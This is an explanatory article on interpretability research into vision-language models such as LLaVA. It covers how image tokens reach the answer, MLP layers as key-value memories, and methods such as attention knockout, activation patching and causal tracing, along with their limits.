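# Locating Stored Information and Tracing Information Flow in Vision-Language Models

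## How a vision-language model turns an image and a question into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a multimodal large language model, is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photo of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", a good VLM answers "Seattle". The model can identify the building from the photo, but the photo usually doesn't show which city it is in, so the model has to rely on a link between the building and the city that it learned in training. Researchers who study the inside of these models therefore try to find where the network stores that link and what route information from the image takes to reach the answer.

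In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a text-only GPT model the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and it reliably continued with "Seattle". In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) replaced the name with a photo and the words "this building", so the model also has to work out which building it is.

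### From the photo to a row of tokens

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It has three parts: an image encoder called CLIP, a small connecting network, and a language model called Vicuna, the language backbone. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder has 24 layers and the backbone has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

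The encoder takes the photo at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. That makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, and *Script* (2025) gives the same figure for the number of visual tokens. The encoder computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each patch. Its layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky beside the tower may already contain something about the tower.

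The connecting network, or projector, converts these vectors into a format the language model can use. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), does this with a single matrix $W$. It computes $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features and $H_v$ holds the converted vectors, which have the same length as the backbone's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers instead. The 576 resulting vectors are called image tokens. The name is slightly misleading because image tokens, unlike text tokens, do not come from a fixed vocabulary and need not match any word.

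The backbone then receives one long sequence, with the image tokens first and the question tokens ("Which", "city", "is", "this", "building" and so on) after them. When Liu and colleagues want short answers, they also append the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase". In a chat model, the sequence usually ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. The backbone predicts the first token of the answer from the last position in the sequence. Because tokenizers split some words into several tokens, an experiment that measures the probability of an answer may be measuring only the probability of its first token.

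How a model was trained affects where it might store a fact. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs and then tuned the model on 665,000 instruction examples. This is much less data than the text used to train Vicuna, so most of the backbone's knowledge about Seattle presumably comes from text. The source is less clear for newer models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of 67 billion tokens that updates only the projector, followed by two stages of about a trillion tokens each that update the whole model. The data include images of named landmarks, so such a model could have learned about the Space Needle from captions as well as from prose.

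### What one layer does

Each position in the sequence carries a vector, and every layer of the backbone adds to it. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

Here, $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the previous layer's output at position $i$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the current layer's attention part, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward layer). Before the first layer, $h_i^{(0)}$ is a projected image vector if $i$ is an image position and a word vector if it is a text position. The formula leaves out normalisation steps, as it does in most papers.

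Because every layer only adds, the final vector at a position is its starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs from all the layers:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} \right).$$

The later experiments depend on being able to delete or swap one term of the sum, let the rest of the computation run, and look at the answer. To produce an answer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the running example, "Seattle" has the highest probability.

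The attention part computes its output in two steps. Position $i$ compares itself with each position $j$ that it may attend to and gives it a weight $A_{ij}$; the weights add up to one. It then collects a transformed copy of each of those vectors in proportion to its weight:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \sum_{k} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(l,k)} \, W_O^{(l,k)} W_V^{(l,k)} \, h_j^{(l-1)}.$$

The index $k$ runs over attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. The MLP part has a simpler input:

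$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{out}^{(l)} \, \sigma\!\left( W_{in}^{(l)} \left( a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)} \right) \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Only position $i$ appears on the right-hand side. An MLP can transform what is already at its position, but it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. So if the vector at the word "building" contains information about the tower in the photo, some attention layer put it there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study text models, and Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) carried it over to LLaVA in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

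The condition $j \le i$ in the attention formula is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the question tokens can take information from the image tokens, but the image tokens can't take information from the question. The activations at the 576 image positions are therefore the same for a given photo whatever the question is. If the backbone identifies "Seattle" at the image positions, it does so even when the user asks only about the colour of the sky. Any selection of what matters for the question has to happen later in the sequence, at the question tokens or at the last position.

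The mask still allows image information to reach the answer by two routes. The last position can attend directly to the image tokens (the direct route), or visual information can pass first into the question tokens and from there to the last position (the text-mediated route). The architecture doesn't determine which route a trained model uses.

Some models relax the causal mask. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small VLM with unrestricted attention over the image and the prompt. Its image tokens can therefore take in the question, so the argument about identical activations does not apply to it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller change in Gemma 3, whose image tokens attend to each other in both directions. Gemma 3 also pools 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens, so one image token does not always correspond to one patch.

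### MLP layers as key-value memories

If attention moves information around, the MLP layers look like a natural place to keep facts. They also have the room. In a typical transformer they account for two-thirds of the parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They proposed treating the two matrices of an MLP as a lookup table:

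$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each $k_i$ is a key, a pattern to compare with the incoming vector $x$. The better the match, the more of the corresponding value $v_i$ goes into the output. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) In a simplified example, one key matches vectors that represent the Space Needle, and its value pushes the prediction towards "Seattle".

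There is decent evidence that MLP layers store information as pairs of keys and values, but a layer's output usually combines many pairs. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer text model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key, such as text that ends with a time range. Lower layers mostly matched surface patterns like a shared last word, and upper layers matched topics. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, the word a value promoted most almost never matched the next word in its key's top passage. In the upper layers the agreement rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top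 word of every value that contributed to it.

Meng and colleagues instead treated the second matrix of an MLP layer as a single associative memory, a matrix $W$ for which $Wk \approx v$ holds for many key-value pairs at once. In this view, each fact is spread across the matrix, overlapping with other facts, rather than stored in its own neuron.

MLPs may not be the only place where models store facts, and "fact" may not be the right word for what MLPs hold. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that attention heads in the upper layers often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based language models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs do at the last token of the subject's name. Qwen3-VL has a Qwen backbone, so its MLPs may be the wrong place to look first.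 *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that what MLP weights store looks more like brittle patterns of word choice than knowledge. The key-value view is best treated as a useful description of the MLPs' arithmetic and a hypothesis about what training stored in them.

### Weights, activations and the word "stored"

Weights are the numbers set during training, which make up the matrices in the encoder, the projector, the attention heads and the MLPs. Activations are the numbers the model computes for one input, such as the vectors $h_i^{(l)}$. Replacing the photo of the Space Needle with one of the Eiffel Tower changes the activations at the image positions but not the weights.

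The link from Space Needle to Seattle is in the weights. It is there when the model is looking at a cat, and it is there when the model is switched off. The information that *this* building is the Space Needle is in the activations. The model computes it from the picture and it lasts only as long as the run. (Recognising the tower also depends on weights, of course, since the model must have learned what the Space Needle looks like. But no weight records that the tower is in this particular photo.)

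Researchers use "stored" for information in both a model's weights and its activations, which makes the two easy to confuse. Basu and colleagues define storage as the way a model's parameters hold facts from the training data, but in their main experiment they copy activations from one run to another to see which layers affect the answer. Meng and colleagues also set out to locate facts in the parameters and began with activations, then turned to the weights as a separate step. Activations can be evidence about weights, but the inference can fail. A layer may affect the answer because it holds the fact, or because it passes on something that another layer retrieved. It is clearer to use "stored" only for information in the weights, and "present" for information that can be found in the activations for one input.

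### Two ways to interfere

Most of the experiments come down to two operations on a running model. Neither changes a weight.

One method, called attention knockout, is to block a connection. To test whether the last position takes the building's identity directly from the image tokens, a researcher picks some layers and sets the attention scores from the last position to all 576 image tokens to minus infinity. This makes the corresponding weights $A_{ij}$ zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. If the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply, that connection mattered. If it barely changes, the information may have come through the question tokens, which the last position can still attend to.

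The other method, activation patching, replaces an activation with one saved from another run. The researcher runs the model on the Space Needle photo and saves the vector at some position and layer. She then runs it on an Eiffel Tower photo with the same question, overwrites the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Seattle", the transplanted vector carried enough information to decide it. This example is called interchange patching because both inputs are intact. Causal tracing is a variant in which the saved vector is used to repair a damaged run.

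### Models with a different entrance for the image

The description so far assumes that the image enters the backbone once, as tokens at the start of the sequence. Qwen3-VL's projector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one image token, but the model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the vectors at the image positions in the first three backbone layers. This design, called DeepStack, in effect adds a fourth term to the layer update at those positions in those layers.

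Whether the extra term matters depends on the model. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object in a photo from red to blue, fed in the altered version either only at the start or only at the later layers, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of answers changed when the altered version came in at the start, and none changed when it came in at the later layers. In the original DeepStack model, 5% changed when it came in at the start and 63% when it came in at the later layers. The later features can still affect Qwen3-VL's answers. In a test with stripes that ran in conflicting directions, they switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. If only the input image tokens in such a model are overwritten, features from the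 original picture still enter at the later layers.

Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), it feeds patches of pixels to the backbone, so the backbone has to recognise what the image shows as well as recall facts about it.

The larger divide is between models that insert image tokens into the sequence and models that use cross-attention. *Flamingo* (2022) introduced gated cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model. In these layers the text positions attend to the image features, and the result is added to the text vectors. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that Llama 3.2 has the same general design. In MOSS-VL, a current model for live video, 12 of the 48 backbone layers are cross-attention layers and the other 36 operate on the text sequence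 alone, according to the OpenMOSS Team's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026).

In a standard cross-attention model, the image features have no positions in the backbone, and Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) point out in *CASA* that the layers never update them. An experimenter therefore has no layer-15 vector for a tower in the image to save or overwrite. Visual information can enter the text only at the cross-attention layers, so an experiment that traces its route has to block or patch it there.

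Böhle and colleagues describe token insertion as the dominant approach and cross-attention models as scarce in the current literature, although they found only a small performance gap on most benchmarks when they trained both kinds in the same way. Research on the internals of VLMs has also concentrated on token insertion. Basu and colleagues limited their study to models with a projector, and all four models that Zhang and colleagues examined belong to the LLaVA series. Findings about the image positions in LLaVA have no direct counterpart in cross-attention models such as MOSS-VL and Llama 3.2.

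## Five different claims about information in a model

Suppose LLaVA looks at the photo of the Space Needle and answers "Seattle". A researcher who has studied how it did so might make any of these claims:

1. Storage: these weights hold the link from the Space Needle to Seattle.
2. Presence: these activations contain the information that the building is the Space Needle.
3. Use: in an ordinary run, the building's identity reaches the answer by this route.
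4. Necessity: the model can't answer correctly without this route.
5. Sufficiency: the model can answer correctly with this route alone.

These five claims sound alike, and it is easy to test one and report another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recurring problem in research on language models, using refusal as an example. If a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may not produce the refusal, however, because something earlier in the network could affect both. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, then the change works on the tested prompts, but the model may still normally refuse by some other mechanism.

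### Storage and transfer

Basu and colleagues distinguish information storage, which is the holding of facts in a model's parameters, from information transfer, which is how information from the prompt passes through those storage locations to the final output. In the running example, transfer carries the building's identity from the photo to the layers that hold the link to Seattle, and then carries the result to the last position.

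They also use different methods, causal tracing for storage and attention contributions for transfer. Attention contributions are the terms that one token adds to another token's vector in the attention sum. They compute these terms from an ordinary run with nothing changed. The terms show that something moved between two positions, but not what it was or whether the answer depended on it.

This definition of transfer depends on knowing where information is stored, so if causal tracing picks the wrong layers, the account of transfer is wrong too. A route is only a set of connections between positions and layers, so a researcher can test whether information moves from the image tokens to the last position without knowing where the model stores "Seattle". "Transfer" also doesn't specify whether a route is used, necessary, or sufficient, which is why the list above has three claims about routes.

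### What would count against each claim

If the MLP weights in layer 3 store the link, removing it from those weights should remove it from the model's answers. If the model still answers "Seattle" for every photo and every wording, either the claim is false or those weights hold only one of several copies. Finding that the vector entering layer 3 already favours "Seattle" and that the layer merely passes this on would also count against the claim.

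A successful edit is weaker support for a storage claim than it looks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits to text-only models often work in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact. Restoring an activation is also weak support, because an activation copied from a clean run already reflects the clean output of every earlier layer that feeds into it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, copying the final vector at the last position will always bring "Seattle" back, but this doesn't show that the link is stored there.

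Presence is much easier to establish, perhaps too easy. The pixels already determine which building is in the photo, so in a loose sense its identity is present at the image tokens from the start. A useful presence claim names a position, a layer and a method of reading, such as a linear probe trained on other photos. The claim fails if the probe does no better than chance on new photos. (A more complex probe might still succeed, but that would be a different claim.)

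Information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, gave VLMs blurred, noisy or dark photos that made them answer wrongly, then replaced the image tokens' activations at one layer with those from the clean photo. Past a certain layer, this no longer repaired the answer. A linear probe and the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation, could still read relevant information past that layer in the five models they tested with both methods.

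Use is hard to test because it concerns an undisturbed run, and every causal test disturbs the run. Interchange patching comes closest to testing it because both inputs are intact. If the model uses the direct route, replacing the Space Needle's image tokens with the Eiffel Tower's should move the answer towards "Paris", even after the question tokens have received the information they need from the image. The claim fails if neither the answer nor its probability changes at any layer where the route could operate.

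The swap has to cover enough tokens, though. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the answer depended on the order of coloured squares. Swapping only the image tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer, but including the strips of background around them in the swap did. The first result was therefore evidence against the claim that the squares' own tokens carry the order, but not against the broader claim that the image tokens do.

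A null result is also weak evidence if the test was unlikely to give any other result. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) studied the errors of three VLMs on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68–91% of the errors, the logit lens found the correct answer in the middle layers. Patching in activations from another example almost never corrected the error, so Zhang concluded that the signal does not causally affect the output. But the other example was always one whose correct answer matched the wrong answer the model was already giving, so the patch would probably not correct the error even if the model did use the signal.

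A researcher can test whether a route is necessary by blocking it. If the model still answers "Seattle", it didn't need the route for that photo. Testing whether the route is sufficient involves corrupting everything else. For the text-mediated route, a researcher can run the model on an image of random noise and copy in the question tokens' activations from the run on the real photo. If the model doesn't answer "Seattle", those activations were not enough.

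*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) applies all three tests of routes to the same models and finds that the results can differ, as when a model recognises an object by the direct route but loses almost no accuracy without it.

### A toy model

The model in this example is invented, and it is far simpler than any real VLM. It has a lookup table with two entries:

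- Space Needle → Seattle
- Eiffel Tower → Paris

Each building gets a score, and the model looks up the one with the higher score. The direct route adds 3 to the building that the image tokens identify. The text-mediated route adds 1 to the building that the question tokens identify. The softmax function turns the two scores, $s_N$ for the Space Needle and $s_E$ for the Eiffel Tower, into a probability:

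$$P(\text{Space Needle}) = \frac{e^{s_N}}{e^{s_N} + e^{s_E}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_N - s_E)}}.$$

In an ordinary run on a photo of the Space Needle, both routes favour the correct answer. The Space Needle scores 4 against 0 for the Eiffel Tower, which gives a probability of 0.98. The swaps in the table use activations from a run on a photo of the Eiffel Tower. Each swap happens after the question tokens have copied the building's identity from the image, so it changes only one of the two routes.

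| What the experimenter does | Space Needle score | Eiffel Tower score | Probability of Space Needle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | Seattle |
| Blocks the direct route | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | Seattle |
| Blocks the text-mediated route | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | Seattle |
| Blocks both routes | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | a coin toss |
| Swaps the image tokens | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | Paris |
| Swaps the question tokens | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | Seattle |
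| Changes "Seattle" to "Portland" in the table | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | Portland |

The model uses the direct route. When the image tokens are the Eiffel Tower's, the model answers "Paris", even though the question tokens still identify the Space Needle. But the direct route isn't necessary, because the answer stays the same when the experimenter blocks it. The direct route supplies three-quarters of the score, yet someone who ran only the blocking experiment and looked only at the answers might conclude that it does nothing.

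The apparent size of the effect of blocking depends on the measure, even for the same intervention on the same model. Accuracy doesn't change, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73 (about 26%), and the difference between the two scores falls from 4 to 1 (75%).

In a real model, the scores before softmax are called logits. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, but they trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers most. The toy model shows one reason. The text-mediated route always adds 1 to the difference in scores, but it raises the probability of the right answer by about 3 percentage points when the direct route is open and about 23 when the direct route is blocked.

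Accuracy can miss a contribution. After the question tokens are swapped, the model still answers "Seattle", but the probability of that answer drops from 0.98 to 0.88, which is the only sign that the text-mediated route contributes.

The logit difference can also rise only because the wrong answer has become less likely. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately can therefore look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately. They also think accuracy can be a good measure for a final check of whether the model gets the answer right.

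### Why the tests can disagree

Blocking one thing at a time can miss causes when either of two would be enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example of this problem from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one at a time finds no cause. The toy model behaves this way if accuracy is the only measure. Blocking either route alone leaves the answer unchanged, and only blocking both shows that the model needs at least one of them.

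In a variant of this example, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's matters only if hers is missing. Some text models have similar "backup heads", attention heads that take over a job when the usual head is disabled. In such a model, a backup head does a job in the blocked run that it doesn't do in an ordinary run.

It is less clear how often simultaneous redundancy occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found backup behaviour but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy, and that when one effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up. If so, each cause makes some measurable difference, as the scores show for both routes in the toy model.

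A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two small circuits. In an OR circuit, either of two components can produce the output, so corrupting one leaves the output unchanged, and when both are corrupt, restoring one recovers it. In an AND circuit, the output needs both components, so corrupting either breaks it, and when both are corrupt, restoring only one does not recover it. A question about a photo can work like an AND circuit. To answer "Seattle", the model needs both the identity of the building and the fact that the question asks for a city, not an architect.

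Sufficiency also depends on what the rest of the model contains during the test. Suppose the toy model gets a blank image that adds nothing to either score, and the experimenter copies in question tokens from the Space Needle run. "Seattle" scores 1 and the other answer scores 0, so the model answers "Seattle". If the image shows the Eiffel Tower instead, the other answer scores 3 and the model no longer answers "Seattle". The text-mediated route is therefore sufficient only when the image doesn't favor a competing answer strongly enough to outweigh it. A sufficiency claim should include what the experimenter put in place of the original picture.

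Sometimes two tests that look independent are the same test. Bhutani and colleagues show this for a model that reads the image before the question. At some layer, let $I$ be the activations at the image positions and $T$ those at the text positions after them, with subscript $c$ for the clean photo and $d$ for the degraded one. (Anything before the image is identical in both runs.) An experimenter can put degraded image activations into the clean run, to see whether the clean ones were necessary:

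$$[I_c, T_c] \rightarrow [I_d, T_c].$$

Or she can put clean text activations into the degraded run, to see whether they are sufficient:

$$[I_d, T_d] \rightarrow [I_d, T_c].$$

Degrading the image activations at one layer of a clean run produces the same state, $[I_d, T_c]$, as restoring the clean text activations at that layer of a degraded run, and the remaining layers do the same computation from there. If the answer is right, the clean image activations were not necessary at that layer and the clean text activations were sufficient, but a paper should count these as one finding. Restoring the image activations in the degraded run is a different experiment because it produces $[I_c, T_d]$. Bhutani and colleagues call the layers where either group alone can recover the answer a redundancy band.

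The text-mediated route has two stages, and evidence for each stage separately doesn't establish the whole route. One experiment might show that the question tokens' activations depend on the image, and another that the answer depends on the question tokens, without the answer depending on the image by way of those tokens. Mueller warns that this kind of dependence isn't always transitive. His example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In a VLM, the colour of the sky might reach the question tokens from the image, while the last position receives from them only the information that the question asks for a city. To support a claim about the whole route, an experiment has to change the image information and follow that change through the question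 tokens to the answer.

### Storage findings and route findings do not imply each other

The last row of the toy model's table changes the stored fact. The answer becomes "Portland", but both scores and the contribution of each route stay the same. If the experimenter now blocks the direct route, the model answers "Portland" with a probability of 0.73. If she swaps the image tokens instead, it answers "Paris", as it did before the edit.

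Knowing where a fact is stored therefore does not reveal whether a particular picture will lead the model to retrieve it. A photo of the Space Needle in thick fog adds nothing to either score, so nothing in the photo leads the model to select the entry for Seattle, even though that entry is intact. In a real VLM, the same weights might produce "Seattle" whenever a user types the tower's name but contribute nothing when the tower appears at an odd angle. Causal tracing can easily miss this because it needs a clean run in which the model gives the answer of interest. If that answer is the correct one, the experiment covers only photos that led the model to retrieve the fact.

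Conversely, finding a route does not reveal which fact the model will retrieve. In the toy model, the scores determine only which entry the model reads, not what that entry contains. A table that listed Portland and Lyon would give the same results in every blocking and swapping experiment, except for the names of the cities. The choice of examples can hide this limitation in real experiments too. Salazar and colleagues patch only between pairs of images for which the model answers both questions correctly, and they ask about things visible in the picture, such as which object it shows or where the object is. That is reasonable for a study of routes, but it can't reveal that a model has stored the wrong city for a building it recognises.

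The two kinds of finding constrain each other only weakly. A model can't look up a building before it has some information about which building it is, so if the link to Seattle is in layer 3, that information has to reach the position where the lookup happens by layer 3. But the same MLP weights operate at every position in the sequence, so the lookup could happen at an image token, at the word "building" or at the last position.

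## Locating stored knowledge with causal tracing

Causal tracing is a standard way to look for the layers that store a fact. A researcher corrupts the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few at a time and checks which ones bring the answer back. For a question about where the Space Needle is, if restoring the MLP outputs of a few layers at one word makes the model answer "Seattle" again, those layers are candidates for storing the Space Needle's location.

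### The procedure in a text model

Meng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a text model with 48 layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", a trace has four steps:

1. Clean run: run the model on the prompt, save all the activations and record the probability of "Seattle", $P_{clean}$.
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer, run the model and record the probability of the same answer, $P_{corrupted}$.
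3. Restored run: repeat the corrupted run, but at one position and one layer (or one window of neighbouring layers) overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Let the remaining layers run and record $P_{restored}$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every position and layer of interest.

The score for each position and layer is the indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{restored} - P_{corrupted}.$$

The total effect, $P_{clean} - P_{corrupted}$, is the gap that a restoration could close. It can be large for a single prompt. In a Space Needle example from Hase and colleagues, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

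Meng and colleagues averaged results across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0% without noise, and noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points (the total effect). Restoring the whole vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring vectors at the last position in the prompt also worked well in the upper layers, as expected.

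To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, they restored the output of only one of the two. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last token of the name, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. At the last position, attention mattered more.

They then restored the whole vector at one layer again, but held all the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring one of the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring a higher layer still did. So a clean early vector is useful only if the MLPs above it can process it. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have this effect. They concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties, which attention later copies to the last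 position.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four other text models: an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. But averages can hide a lot of variation between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that the text model GPT-J knows, and for many of them the effect peaked outside layers 4–9, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Meng and colleagues also found exceptions to the "last token" rule: the decisive word was "Windows" in Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" in Mitsubishi Electric.

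*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* reproduces the averages but describes the pattern as less stable than Meng and colleagues had suggested. On determiner-noun agreement, a grammar task, the MLPs had their strongest effects in layers 30–35, above the attention peak at about layer 25. The method doesn't give the same result for every task, which is mildly reassuring. But an MLP peak is evidently not in itself a sign of a stored fact, because grammatical agreement produces one too.

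### Changing the words instead of adding noise

In a VLM, the subject is in the picture instead of the prompt. To hide it with noise, Basu and colleagues had to corrupt the words "this building" and every image token, of which there are 576 in LLaVA and 729 in multimodal Phi-2 (a VLM with a small language backbone). In text models, the noise usually covers fewer than five tokens.

With that much noise, Basu and colleagues could not recover the answer by restoring MLP or attention layers, even ten at a time. They blame the amount of damage, which is plausible because restoring the vector at "building" still leaves nearly 600 corrupted vectors that later layers can attend to.

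Their alternative keeps the image and changes the words that refer to it. It replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the corrupted question asks which city the Taj Mahal is in. The model can answer this without using the image, and the probability of "Seattle" should drop sharply. As before, they then copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, layer by layer, and check whether the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

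LLaVA's image tokens can't attend to the question, so their activations are the same in both runs and copying them changes nothing. The trace can therefore find effects only at the question tokens and later. If LLaVA retrieved "Seattle" at an image token, the trace would not detect it there.

If the replacement has more or fewer tokens than the original phrase, the positions in the two runs no longer line up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) avoids this in text models by using replacements with the same number of tokens.

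### What Basu and colleagues found

They built a set of 9,700 questions about photos, *VQA-Constraints*, in which each question has its "constraints" marked. A visual constraint is a phrase that refers to something in the image, such as "this director". A textual constraint is a further condition in words, such as "2006" in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?" GPT-4 marked the constraints in most of the questions and the team checked them. The questions came from an existing benchmark of general-knowledge questions about images (OK-VQA), from a set about film directors, and from Meng and colleagues' set of known facts, with photos in place of the names. (The sizes given for these three parts add up to about 7,700, not 9,700, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

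| Model and question | MLP layers with large effects | Smallest window that showed an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, text question that names the subject | 4–7 | 5 |
| LLaVA-7B, photo question with a visual condition | 1–4 | 1 |
| Multimodal Phi-2, photo question with a visual condition | early layers | 1 |
| LLaVA-7B, photo question with a visual and a textual condition | early and middle layers | 6 |

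The first two rows are the main comparison, because LLaVA's backbone is Vicuna and both models answered versions of the same questions. The effects were largest at the words of the visual constraint. When Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time, early attention layers also had effects, though weaker than the MLPs'. A window of three layers gave more consistent traces across questions than a window of one, so they used three for most of their LLaVA results. They conclude that VLMs retrieve facts from earlier layers than text models do and use less "parametric memory", by which they mean that fewer layers have to be restored.

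The first conclusion depends on a difference of about three layers. Basu and colleagues call layers 4–7 "middle" layers, but they are in the first quarter of a 32-layer backbone. Vicuna also needed a window of five layers. If the layer number marks the middle of the window, as it does in Hase and colleagues' work, an effect at layer 4 could come from anywhere in layers 2–6. That uncertainty is about as large as the three-layer difference. One layer was enough in LLaVA and not in Vicuna, which is still a real difference, but it's harder to say how much earlier LLaVA's layers are.

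The conclusion about memory is weaker. A window is the number of layers an experimenter has to restore to see an effect. This depends on how much damage the corruption did and how strongly the rest of the model favours another answer, as well as on how many layers hold the fact. For the questions in the last row of the table, Basu and colleagues traced the textual constraint ("2006") rather than "this director", so the wider spread may come from the position they traced. The set also has only 650 questions of this kind. More conditions may well require more memory, but a fair test would trace the same position with and without the second condition.

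### Choices that change the result

Causal tracing results depend heavily on the kind of corruption, even in text models. Zhang and Nanda traced GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts, once with noise and once with a replacement subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise produced the familiar peak around layer 16. With replacement the peak was barely noticeable, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times higher. They suspect noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend replacement. They don't claim the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

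The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure indirect effects. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a model can sometimes still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly below the original level.

Replacement is limited in a different way, because the trace finds only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "… is the leader of". This can locate components that process the person's identity, but not ones that detect that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" changes both the building and whether the model has to use the photo at all.

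Another option is to change the image. NOTICE (Golovanevsky et al., 2024) uses pairs of images that differ in meaning. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) describes causal tracing with a corrupted image in a model that receives the image through cross-attention. If the text stays the same, the trace at least follows visual information, but it may locate where the model recognizes the building as easily as where it recalls the building's city.

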